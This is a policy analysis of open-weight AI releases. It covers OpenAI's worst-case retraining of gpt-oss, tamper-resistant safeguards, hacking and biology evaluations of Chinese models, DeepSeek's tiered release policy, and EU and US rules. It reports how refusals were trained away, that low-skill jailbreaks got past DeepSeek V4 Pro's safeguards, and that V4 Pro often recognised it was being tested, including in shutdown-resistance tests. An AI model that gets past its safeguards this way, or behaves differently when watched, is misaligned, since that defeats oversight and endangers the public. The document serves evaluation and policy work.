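The retrained model beat the experts on the long questions but scored below them on both tests of laboratory errors. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

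Training for hacking achieved much less. The researchers used 264 practice challenges, but the improvement on professional-level ones was small enough to be due to chance. According to the model card, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI estimates that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but probably not on a live system whose owner is watching for intruders.

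The team also tested models on five simulated computer networks, each requiring an attack from start to finish. No model solved any of them unaided. The paper implies that models had some success with hints, while the model card says they failed with hints too. Many of the failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches, and training on more hacking exercises didn't fix these problems.

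OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cyber even after this training.

The researchers listed several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data was small and lacked, for example, previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and systems that divide a task among several agents have worked better elsewhere. They hadn't tried restoring the biology documents OpenAI filtered out of the original training data. Most of their biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points.

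OpenAI's study also assumed that the attacker had a fixed budget and no help from others. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and publishes the result. Someone else could then start from that improved model. The study didn't cover this possibility, although sharing improved versions is a large part of what people do with open weights.

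### Too weak to be dangerous, or hard to tamper with

gpt-oss clearly lacked durable safeguards, since the researchers removed its refusals with only minor adjustments to the training settings. OpenAI's argument was that the model wasn't dangerous enough to withhold even after somebody had tampered with it.

A simple formula shows the difference. Let c be the dangerous capability an attacker can get from the model as released, g the amount that retraining adds, and T the threshold for High. OpenAI's test asks whether

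c + g < T

A tamper-resistant safeguard makes g smaller. In an invented example, c is 40, g is 15 and T is 70, so the model passes because c + g is 55, which is below T. A safeguard that cut g to 5 would lower the total to 45, making the model safer, but it would have passed anyway. If a later model has a c of 60, the same safeguard lowers its total from 75 to 65, so it passes instead of failing. Under this rule, tamper-resistant safeguards affect the release decision only when a model is close to the threshold, and gpt-oss was apparently too weak for them to affect its release.

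OpenAI's researchers wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High capability level, and that safe releases would then probably need new approaches. Their examples were methods that stop users from training a model for certain tasks, such as the tamper-resistance work by Tamirisa and colleagues, and measures that help society withstand attacks. This is close to the licensing argument, but it is a prediction about later models.

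OpenAI did use one safeguard that might have resisted tampering. It filtered the training data with a tool built for GPT-4o, which looks for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the filtering, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose training data hadn't been cut in the same way. The two models were about equally good at general reasoning. If the filtering had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology once both models had stopped refusing, but it was about as good.

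This isn't very surprising, since a model can learn a subject from half of the documents about it. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed far more of its target material and had a much larger effect. OpenAI also found the result partly reassuring, because if removing the data hardly weakened the model, an attacker might gain little by adding it back. That is reasonable, though the team didn't test it. The important fact for the licensing question is that OpenAI released the weights even though it found no measurable benefit from this safeguard.

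### A larger role for rivals' models

OpenAI's second argument was that similar models were already available. Its researchers said they gave the comparison with those models more weight than in the company's earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open model once it is out.

There is some logic to that, because when a developer has no control over users, it matters more whether the weights give people something new. But the lack of control could also be a reason to give absolute risk more importance, because nobody can withdraw the model if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

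The researchers recognised part of this problem. They warned that developers should consider absolute risk too, since a series of open releases could gradually reach High or even Critical, the framework's top level, without any single one standing out. Judging each release against rivals' models makes this gradual increase possible, and the paper containing the warning helped justify one such release, gpt-oss.

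The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, which makes the result more convincing. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss for harmful tasks but tested the Chinese models largely as released, mostly without a browser. Similar training would probably have raised the Chinese models' scores too, so the extra risk from gpt-oss was likely smaller than the gap in scores.

However, test scores don't measure how easy a model is to use, as the researchers also acknowledged. OpenAI judged marginal risk by the scores alone, although gpt-oss-120b needs far less hardware than a model like DeepSeek's V3.

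The models OpenAI used for comparison also changed during the assessment. At first, OpenAI mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss scored a few points higher. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, too late for SecureBio's tests. OpenAI ran its own tests on them and concluded that they were already capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

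If OpenAI had kept to its June date, it would have had a weaker argument for releasing the same model. It might well have released gpt-oss anyway, because a lead of 3 to 5 points is small and the model was below High. Still, Chinese releases clearly made this American one easier to justify. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's method as a "moving target" that depends on the company's internal rules and has no outside oversight.

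### What METR could and couldn't check

OpenAI asked outside reviewers METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its method. They read an early draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and questioned OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI says it acted on 11.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, while METR's table lists eight, probably because METR considered one only partly addressed. OpenAI made some substantial changes, such as correcting a version of the published-procedures test that had overestimated models' performance and rerunning all the models. It also added training data on laboratory errors and created the test that uses unpublished procedures, for which 12 scientists provided the human scores.

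METR reviewed whether OpenAI had tried hard enough in its experiment to make the model dangerous. OpenAI's guidelines limited the review to recommendations about catastrophic risk that the company could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model as a whole or the merits of releasing its weights. OpenAI alone decided what to conclude from the experiment, so it is misleading to say that outside experts approved the release.

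METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review but removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. In the paper, it described the decision as holistic and based also on threat models and safeguards.

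The missing criteria could easily affect the verdict. On the test of hands-on knowledge, every model that OpenAI compared beat 63%, the 80th percentile among scientists with doctorates. None beat 80%, the score experts get when their most common answers are combined. Whether these models have passed the expert level therefore depends on which score the reader takes as that level.

By METR's count, o3 scored above the expert level on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using at the time. The exception was the test on published laboratory procedures, so the assessment depended heavily on it. The reviewers recommended dropping this test from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests missed. The later test with unpublished procedures supports OpenAI's position, since o3 and gpt-oss both fell short of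 the experts there too. But outsiders still can't tell how close the retrained gpt-oss came to High, or what score would have counted as High.

### Did the safety result decide the release?

The safety findings probably weren't why OpenAI wanted to release an open model. The company promised the model on 31 March, four months before it published the findings, and Altman's earlier remarks and the political argument on release day both suggest that it wanted one for reasons unrelated to any test.

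The promise was conditional, though, and OpenAI may already have had a good idea whether the model would pass. It could choose how capable to make the model. If it aimed below o3 so that the model would pass, safety affected what OpenAI released long before the final tests. The early draft that METR saw contained results for o4-mini, which suggests that the team developed its method on another model first. The paper's reference list gives 16 May as the access date for a source of hacking challenges, so at least some of the work seems to predate both delays. A company that wanted to publish something would have an incentive to choose a model that could pass, but none of this shows that OpenAI chose the model's size for safety reasons.

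OpenAI had also said in advance, in general terms, what would count as a bad result. Its framework requires a model rated High to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, but users could remove the safeguards in gpt-oss. A High rating would therefore probably have stopped the release, unless OpenAI had used its competitor clause. The exact thresholds are secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can check that it applied them as written.

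The July delay is the best evidence that safety work affected what OpenAI did. The company postponed the launch days before it was due, while Chinese developers were leading in open models. Phillips's *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* presented the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep up. The stated reason also fits what OpenAI later published, since it had new tests to build and others to repeat. METR doesn't date its review, but a limit of 14 business days would fit within the 25-day delay.

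The first delay was about performance, and the second may have been partly about performance too, since "more safety tests" is a more flattering explanation than an unfinished product. No evidence of this has come out. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed any bad test result that made it change the model, so the delay shows that the company was willing to wait for safety results, but it remains unknown what OpenAI would have done if they had been bad.

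Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable open-weight models without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. Extensive safety testing therefore wasn't necessary for a company to publish such a model in 2025. It may still have been necessary for OpenAI, which had more to lose from a scandal and had publicly promised to test its model.

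Most likely, competition and politics made OpenAI want to publish, and the safety result removed a possible obstacle. The result may have been pivotal, but only in the sense that it could have stopped the release: a finding of High would probably have kept the weights private for a while. OpenAI held the finished model back for less than a month while it completed its checks, much as the fictional Halden did when its evaluators postponed a release it had already planned. There is no sign that the test results reversed an earlier decision to keep gpt-oss closed.

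OpenAI wrote that the paper's results "contributed to our decision to release the model". This could mean that the results gave OpenAI a reason to release the model, or only that they gave it no reason not to.

### What OpenAI has released since

OpenAI published two more open-weight language models on 29 October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Companies can give them a written content policy and use them to label material that breaks it. They are further-trained versions of the original gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that this training included no additional biology or cybersecurity data, so the company applied its earlier worst-case study to the new models too.

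That seems sound, because the earlier study had already tried to find the most the same underlying model could do. It also means one safety result supported two releases. The second release didn't involve a more capable model or a stronger safeguard, so it adds little evidence about licensing.

Three pieces of weak evidence suggest that OpenAI hasn't published a stronger open-weight language model since then. The entries from July to early November 2026 in OpenAI's list of releases don't include one. When the company reported the first results from its own AI chip that August, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, it used the year-old gpt-oss-120b as a test model. Users were also asking for a successor in 2026, in the OpenAI forum thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*.

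Safety could explain the gap. The argument for releasing gpt-oss depended on the model being below High, and OpenAI's best models are now far above that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rated the closed model GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI couldn't use the gpt-oss argument to publish Astra's weights. It could presumably still build a smaller model that is better than gpt-oss but still below High, unless the researchers' prediction about small models has already come true.

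OpenAI could now argue more easily than in 2025 that a new open model would add little risk beyond that of rivals' models. Moonshot announced its very large Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights within days, so OpenAI could make that argument even for a model considerably stronger than gpt-oss. If the argument were enough to make OpenAI publish, it would probably have done so by now. Either the absolute threshold is preventing a release or OpenAI no longer wants one.

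That enthusiasm may have faded. That same month Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopian hellscape, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. His post isn't company policy, and someone could dislike such a world and still want a few American open models in it. But the post differs sharply from Altman's remark about the wrong side of history, and it concerns who controls AI and who profits from it, which a better safeguard wouldn't change.

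## What Chinese developers release and on what conditions

American developers who argue that an open-weight model adds little risk usually mean little risk beyond what Chinese models already make possible. OpenAI made that comparison for gpt-oss. The argument is strongest if Chinese developers publish their models regardless of what safety tests find, and until recently there was little reason to doubt that they would. In December 2026, however, DeepSeek set out conditions under which it would keep a model's weights private.

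### How far behind the Chinese models are

At least seven Chinese developers publish the weights of models that are strong at coding, reasoning and carrying out tasks on their own, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS. The table lists recent models from four of the best known.

| Developer | Open-weight models | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 |
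| Z.AI | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | June and August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | April 2026, with a new version in August |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B | August and December 2026 |

Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a story from the state news agency Xinhua. Hugging Face's autumn report put the leading open models two to five months behind closed models with similar scores on some benchmarks. According to 凤凰网's account of the report, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 at designing a web page from a single request, and its list price is $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has some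 interest in making them look good.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no such interest, and it found a somewhat wider gap in hacking ability. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The estimate of four to seven months comes from these two results. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

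DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. It did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it was new.

A few months' gap can still mean a large difference in what an attacker could do. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 that same month and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. With partial credit, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

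K3's results on the simulated network were less reassuring. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This suggests that K3 could attack a small, badly protected company by itself once somebody had given it a foothold. It doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-run company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

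AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match the big jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. It hadn't published a newer estimate by late November. Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. The July estimate may therefore now be too high or too low.

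### Safeguards that fail before anyone tampers with them

Researchers at FAR.AI, an American non-profit, tested V4 Pro's built-in safeguards in May 2026. Using methods that need little skill, they got harmful help from the model in 98–100% of attempts in every area they tried, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and terrorism. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), one publicly available jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), written for V4 Pro's predecessor, worked unchanged.

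V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the government testers got past its refusals with even less effort, by asking again. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result for GLM-5.2, which an evaluation placed only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind in safety.

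None of the reported methods for getting past V4 Pro's safeguards involved changing the weights. An attacker could get past its refusals with a prompt, so making them harder to train away would do little good. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data would help more, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model never learned.

These results also suggest that developers with weaker safeguards release no less than others, or only slightly less. Some of the most capable open-weight models in the world have safeguards that a novice can get past, so durable safeguards cannot be a general condition of release.

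Moonshot's release of K3 is an unusually clear test of whether a bad finding would stop a release. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American governments announced that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models, and that K3's safeguards allowed offensive work. Moonshot still released the full system on 27 July, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the weights came out under a custom licence.

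Moonshot had only four days to reconsider a major launch, and the finding that K3 was well behind the leading closed models could have reassured it. But it released K3 knowing that this would add something to what attackers could download.

### Why they publish

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), a news report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, says DeepSeek credits open weights with speeding up research and economic innovation, letting outsiders inspect a model's behaviour, keeping users' data on their own machines, and reducing dependence on any single point of failure. Xinhua's story emphasises affordable AI for less developed countries. These benefits are real, but they don't explain why a company would pay to provide them.

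Webster (2026) offers more self-interested reasons for releasing open weights in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* The attention DeepSeek won in 2025 showed other start-ups that publishing a good model attracts investors and talented staff. Developers who use Alibaba's Qwen models may also buy more Chinese cloud services. Chinese companies also have too few advanced chips to both train new models and serve all their potential customers.

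Chinese developers lose fewer sales by releasing open weights because they are short of chips. Suppose a company has customers for $100 million of hosted AI but only enough chips to supply $30 million. If it publishes the weights and $50 million of that demand goes elsewhere, it can still sell everything it can supply. An American company with enough chips to serve every customer would lose half its sales. This suggests that Chinese companies may become less open as they get more chips, even if nothing changes about safety.

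In a joint report with another committee, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) instead calls the releases a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to create global dependence. It says that efforts to profit from that dependence have begun. The committee is arguing for American countermeasures, so it has reason to see a single plan behind many companies' decisions. But it agrees with Webster that Chinese openness serves interests that have little to do with safety results.

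Some Chinese models stay closed. Alibaba, for example, did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. The two recent Qwen releases in the table have only 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, so they can attract developers without replacing a larger paid service. Google similarly publishes the weights of Gemma and sells access to Gemini. A Chinese developer can therefore hold back its best model for commercial reasons.

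### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's 12-page policy of 3 December 2026 covers four risks: cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. For each, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model DeepSeek intends to release openly must be tested in all four areas without the guardrails that protect the hosted version.

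DeepSeek then compares the model with existing open-weight models and with frontier models, which ChinaTechNews describes as the leading closed models available through a programming interface. The comparison determines the model's tier.

| Tier | Where the model stands | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
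| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis of how close the model is to DeepSeek's red lines, strict mitigations and committee approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | The same analysis, showing a safety margin that DeepSeek has recorded, and committee approval |

DeepSeek gives a model a separate tier for each kind of risk, not an overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could be L1 for biology, manipulation and loss of control but L3 for hacking. L3 in any one area keeps the weights private unless DeepSeek can show the margin.

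The policy makes rivals' releases part of the rule. In the following invented example, evaluators score hacking ability from 0 to 100.

| Event | Strongest open model | Closed frontier | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes model A | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| A Chinese rival publishes a better open model | 75 | 80 | 70 | L1 |
| DeepSeek finishes model B | 75 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
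| An American company launches a better closed model | 75 | 90 | 82 | L2 |

The requirements for both of DeepSeek's models loosen without either model becoming any safer. Model A needs the committee's approval at first, but only the standard assessment once the rival publishes its own weights. Model B drops a tier once the American company starts selling access to something better, even if nobody publishes any weights.

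American companies could also make DeepSeek's rule stricter by slowing down. As ChinaTechNews describes it, the frontier includes only models available through a programming interface, so unlaunched models wouldn't count. If pauses like Anthropic's in November spread and lasted, the frontier would stop rising while DeepSeek's models kept improving, and DeepSeek would reach L3 sooner.

DeepSeek has to record how much each model adds to total risk, as well as how much risk it adds beyond rivals' models. Recording total risk might help limit the ratchet, but the tier depends only on the comparison with rivals, so a model that stays in L1 avoids the stricter conditions however high total risk has become.

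### Where tamper resistance could decide a release

In L2, DeepSeek must give priority to mitigations that still work after release. This is closer to a tamper-resistance requirement than anything else a large Chinese developer has published, but DeepSeek could satisfy the rule with weaker measures if it has no durable ones.

The measures that 智东西 lists specifically for open-weight releases are not very strong. DeepSeek publishes a model card and sometimes a technical report, forbids harmful uses through its licence and usage terms, and watches for reports of problems. But it has mostly used the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what people do with a model. DeepSeek also cleans and filters its training data, which is more promising because the effects stay in the weights. However, AISI found in October that filtering worked well for open protein models but that fine-tuning might undo it.

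A tamper-resistant safeguard could have its clearest effect in L3. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that DeepSeek sets its red line at 100 units of risk and wants a margin of at least 15. A new model carries 92 units of risk once someone removes its safeguards, so the margin is only 8 and DeepSeek keeps the weights private. Researchers then find a safeguard that limits the risk to 78 units even after determined retraining. The margin rises to 22 and DeepSeek can publish the weights. The safeguard would have decided the release, which would make this the clearest example of the licensing channel.

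The safeguard might not stay pivotal for long, though. If a better closed model came out two months later, DeepSeek's model would drop to L2 and the committee could approve it without the L3 margin. The safeguard would then only have brought the release forward by two months. Since the closed frontier has kept moving, a safeguard under this policy is more likely to affect when a model is released than whether it is ever released.

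DeepSeek is also some way from L3, as its V4 Pro was well behind the frontier in AISI's tests. It is closer to L2, because it only has to match the best open model in one area. The committee's judgement about mitigations will therefore probably matter sooner than the safety margin.

DeepSeek can also pause a release, switch to another version of the model or remove the model's dangerous capabilities if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If DeepSeek blocked a model, removed its knowledge of biological weapons and then published it, the removal would have led to the release. Any safety benefit would depend on how easily others could restore the knowledge.

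DeepSeek's tests may not measure how harmful its models could become if users retrained them. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe testing models without external guardrails, but they don't mention retraining a model to be harmful, which OpenAI did when testing gpt-oss. If DeepSeek counts a model's refusals towards its safety margin, it will overestimate the margin, because users can train those refusals away.

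### How V4 Pro would fare

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to evaluate the August version of V4 Pro and published its policy about a week after the results came out. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or block the findings. However, the two are also connected through DeepSeek's policy, which refers to red-line categories from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as ChinaTechNews reports.

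The evaluators compared V4 Pro with its April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. They found V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human scores on some biology tests and might help with problems in laboratory work.

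The model's safeguards were better than in April but still weak against a determined user. When attackers adapted their prompts to get past its refusals, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails increased its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest improvement in biology, but downloaded copies lack these guardrails.

These results would probably place V4 Pro at L1 in every area, so DeepSeek could publish it after only the standard assessment. Its weak safeguards wouldn't raise its tier, because other open models are more capable. Concordia AI itself warns that a less capable model isn't necessarily less risky once people are using it.

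Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) defines L1 by capability, while 智东西 defines it by risk, so it is not certain which one DeepSeek compares. If it compares risk, DeepSeek could put a model with poor safeguards in a higher tier than an equally capable model with good ones. Tamper resistance could then move a model from L2 to L1, and it would matter much more often than if DeepSeek compares only capability.

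Concordia AI's evaluation has limits as evidence about open weights. Its staff used V4 Pro through a programming interface, so they didn't test what happens when someone retrains it. They found that the model often recognised it was being tested, including in tests of whether it would resist being shut down, so it might behave differently elsewhere. The evaluation came out in late November, more than three months after the version it covers, so it can't have influenced the decision to release that version.

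### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek's committee must have at least seven members, including people from its legal, safety, product and management teams, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. The people who evaluate models must be independent of those who manage releases. These arrangements could help a worried evaluator be heard, but people whose company benefits from publishing still make the decision. 刘 questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

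Outsiders can check part of the system. Anyone with enough computing power can download the strongest open models, compare them with a new DeepSeek model and judge whether its L1 rating was plausible. Each model card must also list the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and hasn't promised to publish its analyses of safety margins, so the rule is hardest for outsiders to check when it is applied to the most dangerous models.

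DeepSeek has published only a summary of the policy and has not yet applied it to a release. The best sign that the policy works would be if DeepSeek offered a new model online but withheld its weights for months, citing safety. Even then, the company might be withholding them because it had obtained more chips and preferred to sell access.

### What the Chinese government might do

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that China must encourage "open source and openness". Webster interprets the speech to mean that the government wants both openness and security and hasn't decided how to balance them. Webster disagrees with some observers who took the phrase as a promise to keep publishing weights whatever the risk. The phrase appeared in a government plan from 2017, before modern language models existed. The next of Xi's four points called for AI to be secure and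 controllable, and Xi ended by asking for better protection against loss of control.

Webster also argues that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and therefore must not have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That seems likely, but officials may also have been slow to examine the models or unsure how to assess them. Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests might lead to a ban, but he doubts that fear of dissidents using AI will, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely.

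Official statements expressed more concern about AI in the autumn. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that advanced models were beginning to slip out of human control and that runaway improvement might threaten humanity's survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no equally authoritative Chinese outlet that had gone so far. Officials read *Qiushi* for signs of where policy is heading, though its essays aren't rules.

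However, the draft export controls of 16 October would, at least for now, treat open-source releases more leniently than other exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the controls cover 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said it wanted most AI technology to remain freely exportable, though one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

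The draft favours open source by making licensing easier, but it could still let the state block a release. A model's weights aren't public before their first release, so a developer might need a licence to publish a model on the list, depending on the final wording. Officials could grant licences routinely for years and then refuse one for a model that alarmed them.

Companies would probably have some say in how strict such rules became. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to an earlier state-backed AI risk framework (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, says China may come to consider the most capable models too dangerous to release, especially in open form (quoted in Shen, 2026).

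### Will China release regardless?

The claim fits Moonshot best. It published K3 on schedule after two governments had reported that the model's safeguards didn't prevent offensive hacking, and Moonshot had no known public rule that would have prevented the release.

Z.AI is a less clear case. It delayed the full weights of GLM-5.3 while security partners and its own evaluators examined the model, so it is apparently willing to delay a release for testing. But it eventually published the weights, and it hasn't reported a result that would have made it stop. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent had two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release. This shows that Tencent was interested in safety evidence, but not what it would have done if the tests had found problems.

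The claim is wrong for Alibaba, which already keeps some of its strongest models closed. Its reasons seem to be commercial, so better safeguards probably wouldn't change them. Of the five developers, only DeepSeek is known to have written down when a safety finding would prevent an open release, but its current models are probably too far behind for that rule to affect them.

None of this matters much to an American developer making comparisons with Chinese models, because one Chinese company releasing its weights is enough for the comparison. Suppose seven companies could each build the same dangerous model, and each independently had an 80% chance of keeping it closed. The chance that all seven would do so would be 21%. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers, which would make it even less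 likely that all of them would hold back. Fewer companies can build models near the frontier. If only two could build the model, the chance that both would keep it closed would be 64%.

The companies' decisions wouldn't be independent if the government stepped in, because a single order from Beijing could stop all seven from releasing weights, even those that would have published without hesitation. Voluntary policies like DeepSeek's probably can't stop strong Chinese weights from appearing. Whether they keep appearing depends more on what the Chinese government comes to fear.

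## Whether American and European rules could make safeguards count

Competition gives most developers little reason to pay for safeguards that survive tampering. A government could create one by requiring these safeguards for release, making developers pay for harm, or buying only models that have the safeguards. The European Union has binding rules that could work this way. American rules mostly do not restrict open-weight models, although members of Congress have proposed much stronger ones.

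### Europe's exemption for open models

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence can skip the documentation but still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

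The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, limits on commercial use disqualify a model. Meta's Muse Glimmer has an Apache licence, so it could qualify, but Muse Spark Open probably couldn't.

A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about

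6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

operations, which is over the line. With 15 trillion tokens it would need 4.5 × 10^24 and could keep the exemption. Safeguards don't enter into the calculation.

Above the line, open and closed developers have the same extra duties. They must test their models, partly through simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives the details. Signatories agree to decide before release whether the risks from weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control are acceptable. They also agree to make their safety measures robust enough for the way they plan to release the model, including against attacks such as harmful fine-tuning.

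This is probably the closest thing to a tamper-resistance requirement now in force. A company that published a dangerous model with only ordinary refusals as a safeguard would struggle to show that it met the standard. But the Code doesn't specify how much retraining a safeguard must withstand, and developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. They can also argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that a model isn't dangerous even after retraining. Companies that don't sign the Code have to show compliance another way, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

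The Code also lets comparisons with other models reduce some of a signatory's duties. A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. METR (2025) included this category in a template policy based mainly on the Code. The Code's requirements for protecting weights from theft don't apply to a model that is less capable than one people can already download. That exception makes sense for theft, but rivals' releases can therefore loosen European duties too.

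Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. Foreign developers have the same duties if they offer a model in Europe, including by posting its weights online. A fine is a weak threat, though, to a Chinese start-up with no European business. If a licence clearly excludes Europe, a European company that builds the model into a product may take on the developer's duties. European businesses might then prefer models with better safety evidence, but an attacker could still download any of them.

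### American support before the summer of 2026

The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, discussed requiring government approval for open weights in its 2024 report on open models but recommended monitoring the risks instead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan went further in July 2025 by encouraging open weights.

The administration kept to a voluntary approach in its executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order required agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. A classified test of hacking ability would determine which models the framework covered. The order expressly didn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

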